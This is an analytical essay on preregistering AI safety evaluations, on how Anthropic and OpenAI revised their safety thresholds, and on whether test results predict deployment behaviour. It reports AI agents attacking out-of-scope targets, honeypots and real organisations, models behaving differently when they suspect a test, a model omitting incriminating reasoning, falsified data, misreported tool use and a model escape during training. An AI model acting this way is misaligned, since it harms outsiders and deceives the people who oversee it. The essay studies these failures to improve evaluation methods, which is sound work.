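PRML's author says it proves that "the bar was locked first", which is slightly too strong. A timestamp proves only that a file existed by a certain time, so a developer could run the test on Monday, see two violations, register a rule on Tuesday that allows two, and publish Monday's result on Wednesday. The author acknowledges that PRML can't yet tie a registration to evidence from the run. Adding that link is the largest item in a six-month, $30,000 plan, and the project had received no outside funding when its funding appeal was last updated.

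Even a dated record of the run wouldn't rule out an earlier, undisclosed test by the developer. Evaluators can make such a test less useful by choosing part of the design at random. In the biology trial, Hong and colleagues registered the times from which they would take random numbers published by a public NIST service, then used those numbers to assign people to groups. The developer of the payments agent could register the plan on Tuesday and use a random number published on Wednesday to select the 473 jobs. Nobody could have tested the agent on exactly those jobs beforehand, although a secret test on others from the same collection would still give a good idea of the result.

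A timestamp also can't show that the criterion is sensible, that the evaluator applied it correctly, or that the result is right. PRML doesn't claim that it can.

The project has already changed its own criteria. The author had promised to stop seeking money and only maintain the tool unless another testing framework adopted it by December 1, 2026. The deadline in the appeal is now February 1, 2027, and closing a single paid contract also counts as success. The new test is easier to pass, but the author published a correction that describes the old version, so donors can judge the change for themselves.

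### Elicitation and the need to iterate

Evaluators often object that they can't fix a test in advance because finding out what a model can do takes trial and error. They may need dozens of attempts to find the right instructions and tools, and if they had to register the first attempt, they would underestimate the model. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* raises a similar problem for researchers who build predictive models. Its proposal begins with questions they can answer before training and doesn't ask them to fix the type of model in advance, as this can be "needlessly restrictive".

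The solution for AI evaluations is the same as for comparing designs. The evaluator tunes the setup on practice tasks and freezes it, then registers it and runs it once on tasks that nobody has used. The evaluator can also register a minimum effort, such as 200 hours of work on the practice tasks. Without a minimum, a developer could stop trying as soon as the model's score looked reassuring.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) goes further, proposing that researchers who study language models in general explore on current models, then register a test on a model that doesn't exist yet. The registration lists the prompts and settings, the rules for deciding which outputs are valid, and the conditions that the next model has to meet. Nobody can tune the test to an unreleased model, and the paper finds that results from trying many analyses often don't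 carry over from one model to another. This method would work for a claim such as "longer instructions make agents stray more often", but it wouldn't help a developer decide whether to release a particular model.

Evaluators who preregister their criteria can also still use unplanned findings. If a model completes a dangerous task on the fortieth unplanned attempt, that refutes the claim that the model can't do it. Unplanned attempts are a problem only when someone uses them to support a reassuring conclusion.

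### Gaming published criteria

Developers can train specifically for a published criterion. If the payments agent's developer learned from the registration that half the jobs contained a password in a settings file, it could train the agent to ignore passwords in settings files. The agent might then pass the test and still use a password it found in an email.

The evaluator can preregister a test without revealing the tasks by publishing the definition of a violation, the sample size, the decision rule and a hash of the tasks. After the test, the evaluator releases the tasks or shows them to independent reviewers, who can check them against the hash. This method doesn't work if the developer runs the test alone, because the developer then knows the tasks from the start.

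Developers can also game a test by choosing a standard they know they will meet, so they should not keep the whole registration secret. Publishing the standard lets critics object before the test, but it doesn't ensure that the standard is a good one. xAI fixed and published a limit of 1 in 2 on its models' dishonesty rate, which was still far too lenient. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* likewise warns that registration doesn't guarantee construct validity.

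### Abandoned registrations

A developer could register many tests and publish only those that the system passes. If an agent strays in exactly 1 percent of runs and the developer registers ten separate tests under the 473-run rule, the agent has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one, by the same arithmetic as for the five tests above. The published test would have a genuine timestamp and no departures from its plan.

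Medicine hasn't eliminated this problem, even among expensive trials. When Kaplan and Irvin looked for the main results of 84 large trials, they found that 10 had never been published. They could count the missing ones because public grant records listed the trials. If a developer keeps its hashes private, nobody outside the company can tell that an abandoned test ever existed.

Registrations should therefore appear in a public list from the start, even if some of their contents stay hidden, and each should have a due date for results. Evaluators also need a rule for when they may abandon a test, since tests sometimes break. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes that researchers register the share of invalid outputs above which they will discard a model and move on to the next. The payments developer could similarly void the test if more than 5 percent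 of the runs need replacing, and publish the reason.

A customer or regulator could then reject a pass unless the developer discloses every registered test of the same system. Three passes in three tests would be good evidence, while one pass in ten would be a reason to keep the agent away from the payments program.

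## Can criteria stay fixed while AI capabilities change?

A safety framework has to last for years, unlike the registration for the payments agent, which has to last for only one test. During those years, models gain abilities that the framework's writers never tested for. Developers therefore revise their frameworks, and people disagree about how freely they should.

Critics of easy revision argue that a threshold matters only when it stops a company from doing something it wants to do, and that it can't do this if the company can rewrite it whenever a model gets close. Defenders of revision reply that nobody can write a good threshold for a model several generations away. An old threshold may measure the wrong thing, and a company that sticks to it may focus on a minor risk and miss a serious one.

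Much depends on whether the company changes the test, the threshold, or what it promised to do when a model reaches the threshold. An outdated test is a good reason to write a new one, but not to drop the promise.

### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's policy has the best-documented history. These are the main changes, mostly from the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a set of safeguards, and higher levels are stricter.

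| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind its models | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Stops naming tests in advance; reaching the threshold for autonomous replication now prompts more testing instead of stricter safeguards; adds a threshold for AI research | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold; drops a promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels |
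| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats don't depend on theft |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause; replaces two research thresholds with one | One company can't keep risk low alone |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies that the research threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers found the wording ambiguous |
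| 3.3, May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel weapons | To track the threat better |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrows the research threshold | To catch only accelerating progress |

Some of these changes are easy to defend. In a review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy. The threshold was still work that takes an expert two to eight hours, and Anthropic thought the new tasks measured this better. Anthropic also found that one round of tests had finished three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that hurried testers are worse at drawing out a model's abilities. That may be true, but the extension also relaxed a deadline the company had just missed.

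The change to ASL-3 security came in the same month that Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, recalls that some people had expected ASL-3 to stop even technical employees with authorised access from stealing a model. He considers that goal unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but the change still made the requirement easier to meet.

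### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". In version 3.0, Anthropic removed this language and moved protection against theft by state-level attackers from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

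Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. It still promises to delay development in a few situations. One is when it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but that promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the rewrite that thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't establish that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory study finished only after more powerful models were available. Governments had also acted slowly, and Anthropic thought it might be impossible to meet the strictest requirements alone.

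Karnofsky adds that the promise to pause was distorting Anthropic's assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required the company to slow down or stop, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models hadn't crossed them. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments. This is a serious argument against strict consequences, but it applies mainly when a developer grades its own models, because an outside evaluator with no stake in the release would feel less of that pressure.

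The change to the AI research thresholds is the hardest to defend. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy's lower threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, it dropped the threshold and kept only a version of the higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

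Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its Risk Reports may cover some of what the affirmative case would have contained. It also added a new threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. But it removed a threshold as its models were approaching it, which is what critics of easily revised criteria predict.

Anthropic narrowed the surviving threshold again in July. AI must double the rate of progress, and progress must also run at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. If progress would have fallen to half its former pace without AI tools, and the tools keep it at the old pace, AI has doubled the rate but the threshold isn't met. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't suggest. The narrower wording suits this purpose and also makes the threshold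 harder to reach.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic's policy always allowed revision and had an escape clause. In the first version, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency". In the second, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund therefore think that the promise to pause was always conditional and that Anthropic was unlikely to keep it. They reacted negatively to the rewrite at first, but came to prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. They still worry that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

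In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi agrees that announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but he still counts it as a broken promise because people had relied on it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" but still wants Anthropic held to account for abandoning it.

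Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression of a binding commitment, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. He also says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. The case for dropping the pause therefore rests mostly on the disadvantage to a company that pauses alone, and much less on any finding that the thresholds measured the wrong thing. That disadvantage may be a good reason to change a policy, but a threshold is supposed to hold even when a company has that kind of reason to change it.

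### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. It promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development.

In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would "soon" reach its High threshold for cybersecurity, according to CISO Marketplace's *OpenAI signals imminent cybersecurity high threshold as GPT-5.2-Codex transforms defensive security* (2026). In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at that level. The model's system card describes this as a precaution, so OpenAI applied the safeguards without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had done the same with its ASL-3 safeguards. When a developer takes this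 approach, an ambiguous test result leads to more protection.

In August, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out Critical for its next model, Astra. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits of every severity, without human intervention.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

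OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave the same two conditions in September, when the company concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI therefore did not change the definition in the month when loosening it would have been most convenient. It based its conclusion about Astra on expert assessments and on public and private automated benchmarks.

Words like "many" and "hardened" still leave room for judgement. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes an OpenAI vice-president who described Astra as able to exploit flaws "without a person guiding each step". An attack in which a person stepped in twice would fit her description but not the first condition. Her description was probably shorthand, but it shows how people could come to apply a definition differently while its wording stays the same.

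OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after announcing the designation. The new restrictions included stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also accepted a commercial cost, warning that its safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

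OpenAI was able to release the model after it reached the Critical threshold because OpenAI itself decides when it has sufficiently minimised the risk. A developer has less reason to deny that a model has crossed a threshold if it can still sell the model, which fits Karnofsky's argument. But outsiders learn little from the threshold about what OpenAI would refuse to release.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

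OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work to users. She also said it had improved on "model laziness". These results may be connected, since an agent that gives up less often has more chances to get round an obstacle by leaving its scope.

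Jain's statement identifies the properties OpenAI cared about, but neither The Irish Times nor Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports a test, a pass mark or a published document containing the standard. The Critical threshold couldn't have served as the standard, because it concerns what a model can do in cyberattacks, while the complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra concerned how it behaved. The decision also didn't follow from the September 20 escape of a model in training, because that was a different model.

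A decision follows a criterion if an outsider who knew the criterion and the test results could have predicted the decision. Astra's Critical designation comes fairly close to this standard, since the definition was public beforehand, although experts had to judge whether the model met it. As far as the public evidence shows, OpenAI cited a criterion for the GPT-6.1 decision only after making it. OpenAI may have had an internal rule dated before the decision, and publishing that rule would show that the decision followed it.

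OpenAI gave up a product launch, so there is little reason to suspect that it chose the standard to suit itself. But suppose GPT-6.1 Astra left its scope in 3 percent of test runs and OpenAI then releases a successor that does so in 2 percent. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the limit had always been 2.5 percent or OpenAI had raised it from 1 percent to 2.5.

### Ways to change a criterion openly

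A version log is the simplest method. Anthropic's website has every version of its policy, with marked-up comparisons for several smaller revisions but not for the 3.0 rewrite. The log gives reasons for most changes but doesn't show the changes alongside models' test scores. A reader has to compare two entries and an outside analysis to see that the lower research threshold disappeared as models approached it. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated log for Astra's system card, so readers can follow changes to its account of that one model.

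An amendment offers more protection if it is dated before the results. In the biology trial described earlier, researchers lowered the yield required for success before their analysts knew who had used a language model. AI developers can rarely amend criteria before seeing any relevant results, because they see scores from earlier models and from versions saved during training. They could instead apply each amendment only from the next model onwards, and publish the current model's verdict under both the old and new rules.

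If the developer of the payments agent raises the limit from 1 run in 100 to 1 in 50, four violations in 473 runs change from an inconclusive result to a pass. This is because an agent that commits a violation in exactly 2 percent of runs would have four or fewer violations only about 4 percent of the time. Reporting both verdicts would let readers see that the agent passed because the developer raised the limit.

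Medical researchers also use adaptive trials, in which the plan states beforehand how early results may change the rest of the trial. Extending the 299-run test to 473 runs after one violation raised a 1 percent agent's chance of passing to about 7.6 percent. A developer who wants the option of extending can pay for it with a longer first stage:

1. Run 350 tasks. Pass the agent if it has no violations, and stop without a pass if it has two or more.
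2. If it has exactly one, run 170 more tasks and pass it only if it has no further violations.

For an agent that strays in 1 percent of runs, the chance of passing is

0.99^350 + 350 × 0.01 × 0.99^349 × 0.99^170 ≈ 0.030 + 0.019 = 0.049

which is back under 5 percent. An agent that strays in 0.2 percent of runs passes about 74 percent of the time, almost as often as in the fixed 473-run test, and needs about 410 runs on average. An adaptive plan can also state when to replace a test, for example once every new model scores above 90 percent. It can't help with a change that nobody anticipated, such as the discovery that a threshold describes the wrong danger.

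A developer can ask for outside approval of those changes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, but does not need its approval. Since April 2026, the trust has had the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of the policy on or before the day it takes effect, which may leave critics no time to object.

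Karnofsky would worry that outside control makes bad policies hard to fix. He wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", without making every change hard. A developer could come close to this by requiring a month's notice and outside approval only for amendments that would make it easier for its current models to pass. It could then correct an ambiguous definition or tighten a threshold immediately.

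### A record of changes and scores

To test whether criteria tend to loosen as models approach them, researchers would need a dated record of every change to a threshold, with the old and new wording and the scores of the developer's most capable models at the time. People who hadn't seen the scores would label each change as looser, tighter or neutral. The researchers would then compare the changes made when a model was close to the threshold with those made when none was.

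Counting changes wouldn't be enough, because developers study a threshold more carefully as a model approaches it and will find real flaws. Some of those flaws should make the threshold too lenient, so honest corrections should sometimes tighten it. If nearly all the changes made when a model was near the threshold loosened it, convenience would be a more likely explanation than honest correction. The comparison with earlier changes is needed because the first thresholds may have been too strict. Anthropic set its original threshold for autonomous replication as a stopgap while it learned more about the threats, and later decided that those abilities didn't call for ASL-3 safeguards.

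The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic eased a security requirement in the month it first applied and dropped a research threshold as its models approached it, while OpenAI kept its definition of Critical as Astra crossed that threshold. Three cases from two companies are too few to show a tendency. But Anthropic alone has revised its policy eight times, and at least eleven other developers have frameworks, so there are more changes to study. The scores will be harder to get, especially for models that a company tested but never released.

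## Do test results predict behaviour in deployment?

A fixed criterion is useful only if a system that passes it also behaves well in use. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test conditions. Researchers disagree about whether safety tests have enough external validity to support a safety claim, or whether only observation under realistic conditions can support one.

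Evaluators can run a controlled test before the system can hurt anyone, repeat it, and include dangerous situations that seldom arise in ordinary use. But they can include only situations they have thought of, and a model may recognise the test and behave differently. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who finds it "very difficult" to ensure that we can infer much from results beyond the settings tested. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a research nonprofit, still ranks evaluations among the best safety evidence the industry has, which is compatible with Mallen's view because the best available evidence may still be weak.

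### Two tests with opposite results

Two tests of the same pair of OpenAI models provide some of the sceptics' best evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which agents attempt extremely hard hacking exercises near a "honeypot", a system that holds an answer but is outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4 percent of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while GPT-6 Astra never attacked it.

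The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also gave agents hard hacking exercises, but simulated the whole environment, including an internet connection that seemed to have been left on by accident. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

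Astra looks much safer than Sol in the first test and much worse in the second. Yet both tests measure nearly the same thing: whether an agent stuck on an exercise will attack something outside it. If results don't carry over between tests this similar, there is little reason to expect them to carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI acknowledges that its honeypot test covers only two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks.

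### Simulated and live internet

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in July in which seven models attempted hacking exercises with live internet access. In ten runs (8.2 percent), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The 95 percent interval for that rate is about 4.5 to 14.4 percent if the runs were independent.

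It would be a mistake to compare 29.2 percent with 8.2 percent and conclude that agents behave better when the consequences are real. The studies differ in too many ways:

| | Full simulation | Live internet |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To see whether agents attack out-of-scope targets | To compare two sets of hacking exercises |
| Models | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra and earlier OpenAI models | Seven models, including Claude Mythos 5 (43 runs) and GPT-5.6 Sol (35 runs) |
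| Outside world | Language models produced every response | Real websites and people |
| Result | 29.2 percent for Astra, 6.3 percent for Sol | 10 of 122 runs |

The 8.2 percent combines seven models with different violation rates, so a different mix of models would have given AISI a different figure. Mythos 5 had violations in 21 percent of its runs and accounted for nine of the ten runs with violations. Sol's rate was 3 percent, and the other five models had no violations in 44 runs.

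Sol allows the closest to a direct comparison, because both studies report results for it. Its one violation in 35 runs on the real internet is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5 to 14.5 percent. That range includes the 6.3 percent from the simulation, so the data don't show whether Sol behaves differently in the two settings.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the unsanctioned actions were part of a single sustained effort. The uncertainty is therefore greater than the interval indicates.

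The agents' instructions also mattered. In the live study, AISI had not specifically told agents to avoid using the internet against outsiders, and some faulty prompts implied that the exercise had no solution within its intended scope. The system card reports two versions of the simulated test. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Even the higher rate is less than half the 29.2 percent reported later the same month, so the rate seems to depend heavily on details of the test, the model version or the scoring.

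In both studies, AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to stop people from using a model for hacking. Neither rate therefore estimates what would happen with the public version, and neither study shows whether the filters would have stopped these actions. But the conditions are realistic for laboratories testing their own models, and the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 also happened during evaluations.

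For Mythos 5 and Sol, the live study refutes the claim that an agent takes no action outside its scope. AISI had allowed internet access, but no owner of an outside system had permitted the agents' actions. Astra's simulation results are harder to interpret. Two violations in 500 runs contradict a claim of zero, but they don't establish whether Astra meets a limit of 1 in 100, because a test that allows two violations needs 628 runs. It is also debatable whether an attack on a fictional target counts as a violation if the agent knew the target was fictional.

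AISI couldn't tell to what extent Astra knew it was in a simulation. Astra often raised the possibility in its reasoning and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real situations. But in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their scope.

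### Measuring evaluation awareness

People usually worry that evaluation awareness will make a model behave better during the test. The AISI results suggest it could also make a model behave worse, because the model thinks nobody can get hurt. Either way, the rate of bad behaviour measured in the test would differ from the rate in deployment.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a transcript to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also used one monitor to search the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and another to search for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about oversight. Some of their results were:

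| Source of transcripts | Separate copy identified a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations with a regenerated reply | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-bench coding problems | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first measure shows whether a transcript contains enough clues to identify it as a test. The other two show whether the model said, while working, that it suspected a test. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, so low figures in the last two columns don't prove that it was unaware. The separate copy relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, and sometimes mistook schoolwork for a test.

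In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that verbalised awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. Apollo's 2026 figures, in the Astra system card, are higher. At one high reasoning-effort setting, Astra expressed awareness in 41.1 percent of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7 percent. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6 percent. The tests differ, so these numbers don't form a single trend.

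A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo and OpenAI, 2025) found by experiment that being aware of a test made models less likely to misbehave covertly than being unaware of it.

The newer evidence is weaker. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and with Sol, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 53 percent less often for Astra. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. Those tasks therefore don't explain Astra's advantage, but Astra could have behaved better because it recognised other tasks as tests without saying so. OpenAI also found that Astra can control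 its written reasoning better than Sol can and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo thinks low rates like Astra's provide little evidence about a model's alignment, because Astra so often suspected it was being tested and Apollo had only three days for its work.

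The safety case for the payments agent failed because nobody had shown that the agent behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. A developer could check this by running the agent on the same jobs in two groups, with clues in one group that make the test obvious. As with the comparison of designs, detecting a small difference could take hundreds of runs in each group. The developer would also need a way to confirm that the agent did not suspect a test in the other group.

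### People who use the model

Testing a model on its own also leaves out its users. Some users can spot a mistake in a dangerous answer, ask again and combine the result with their own knowledge, while others may be unable to use even a correct answer. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring "harmful capability uplift", which counts only how much a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm beyond what search engines and other ordinary tools provide.

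They would compare people working with ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Their main measure is the uplift ratio,

*U* = performance with the model / performance without it

If 10 percent of people complete a task unaided and 30 percent complete it with the model, *U* is 3. The model-only condition shows whether the users contributed anything. If the model alone completes the task 40 percent of the time, its users are lowering the success rate. In the novice biology trial described earlier, *U* for completing all three core tasks was about 0.8.

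Vaccaro and colleagues like the ratio *U* because it is unitless and easy to compare across tasks, but it doesn't show the absolute size of the change. A rise from 1 to 5 percent and a rise from 10 to 50 percent both give a ratio of 5, although the second adds ten times as many successes. If nobody succeeds unaided, *U* is infinite, which they treat as a warning that requires the highest level of scrutiny. In a small trial, one person's lucky success with assistance could produce that result.

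Their statistical advice is more useful. Missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so they want trials large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter. They also want a developer who claims there is no uplift to show that the effect lies within limits set beforehand, rather than just report a result that isn't statistically significant.

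Uplift trials also have an external validity problem, because researchers can't ethically ask people to make a weapon and have to use harmless proxy tasks instead. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks on many dimensions to measure how similar they are, then checking whether results on a proxy predict results on similar tasks. In their example of a passing standard, the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in results on those tasks. A proxy could meet that standard and leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and extending the prediction to a dangerous task would add further uncertainty.

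Users also matter for the scope claim. In AISI's simulation, Astra asked permission to take certain actions in 81 percent of the runs examined. In 27 percent, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A real user might have refused permission or approved the request without reading it, and a test without people can't show which is more likely.

Longer conversations cause a similar problem. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic published a paper on November 13, 2026, arguing that a model's answers to isolated prompts, and the share of them it refuses, can be a poor guide to its conduct in real use. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect refusal score but fail people who need a kind reply and directions to human help. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user seems to be helping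 a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but together they reveal a romance scam.

Anthropic recommends using a second model to play the user and respond to the tested model, which fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. This is a stricter test, but the score depends on the conversation's length. A model with an independent 1 percent chance of giving a bad reply each time would fail about 18 percent of 20-reply conversations, so evaluators have to fix the length in advance. They also need evidence that the simulated users behave like real ones.

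Anthropic wants tests to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful help. It also says that a language model grading the replies may mark a harmful one as safe because it includes a warning. Replacing single prompts with simulated conversations wouldn't fix this grading error.

### Forecasts checked against real use

The most direct way to find out whether tests predict behaviour in deployment is to register predictions, release the system and compare the predictions with the logs. Williams and colleagues came close to doing this with GPT-5.4. They took real ChatGPT conversations with earlier models, removed the last reply and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. A grading model counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, and they used the resulting rates as their forecasts. After GPT-5.4's release, they measured the same 20 rates in real conversations with GPT-5.4.

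For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers compared their forecast with a naive one that assumed the rate would be the same as the previous model's. For nine kinds, they could also compare it with a forecast based on OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation predicted some changes in behaviour accurately. GPT-5.2 had lied about its tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207. Across three releases, two of which the researchers analysed only afterwards, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, compared with 7 of 13 for the test of difficult prompts. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

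The worst error was a 21-fold underestimate of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The naive forecast of 11 was much closer. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix.

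The registered tests were less favourable than these examples suggest. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20. By then the model was in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the figures they were using for comparison. The lower the *p*-value, the harder it is to attribute the simulation's advantage to chance:

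| Forecasts | Simulation against the naive forecast | Simulation against the test of difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | *p* = 0.64 | *p* = 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before anyone saw the outcomes | *p* = 0.20 | *p* = 0.006 |
| Corrected after the outcomes were known | *p* = 0.66 | *p* = 0.047 |

The simulation never convincingly beat the assumption that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues decline to call the last result in the right-hand column confirmatory, even though its p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The forecasts made before release, the kind a developer would need for a release decision, didn't significantly beat either alternative. Still, this is much better evidence than most safety tests provide, because outsiders can see how wrong the forecasts were. Both corrections made the simulation look worse, and registration makes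 such corrections hard to leave out.

The forecasts cover ChatGPT conversations rather than agents. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the agents' tools. They replayed GPT-5.4's past work with the same model and got misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones. This tests the simulator, but it doesn't show how well they can forecast a new model's behaviour.

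When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with Astra, the monitor flagged 34 for serious misbehaviour, a checkable rate of about 1 in 1,600. That is below the scope claim's limit of 1 in 1,000, but it doesn't show that the limit was met, because serious flags aren't the same as violations. Another 13.6 percent of tasks had milder flags, and some of those may have involved actions outside the agent's scope.

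A study to settle the scope claim would first define a violation in a way that applies equally to tests and real logs. Before release, the developer would register the naive forecast and two others, one from its ordinary tests and one from a simulation. Suppose one forecast is 1 violation per 1,000 runs, and the developer counts a forecast as accurate if it is within a factor of two. That forecast would be accurate if 20,000 logged runs contained between 10 and 40 violations. If it were exactly right and the runs were independent, the count would fall outside that range less than 1 percent of the time. If the true rate were four times as high, there would be about 80 violations, and the forecast would almost certainly fail.

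After several releases, it would be clear whether ordinary tests predict behaviour as well as realistic simulations do, and whether either does better than assuming no change. People who don't know the forecasts would have to read a random sample of the logs, because a grading model that misses some kinds of violation would miss them both before and after release. The developer should also include models that it uses only internally. Otherwise, nobody would check the forecasts for models like GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled because of how it behaved.

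Such a study would work only for fairly common failures. OpenAI says its own simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If one forecast is one catastrophic action in 100,000 runs and another is one in 10 million, 20,000 runs without one would be unsurprising under both.

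## How much evidence is enough?

Developers can check forecasts of common failures against their logs, but they can't wait for catastrophes to test forecasts of those. They have to decide beforehand how much evidence they need to judge a system safe enough to use. Some people think developers should have to show that the risk is below a stated number, as in other safety-critical industries. Others think sound methods and reasoned judgement are the most anyone can demand today.

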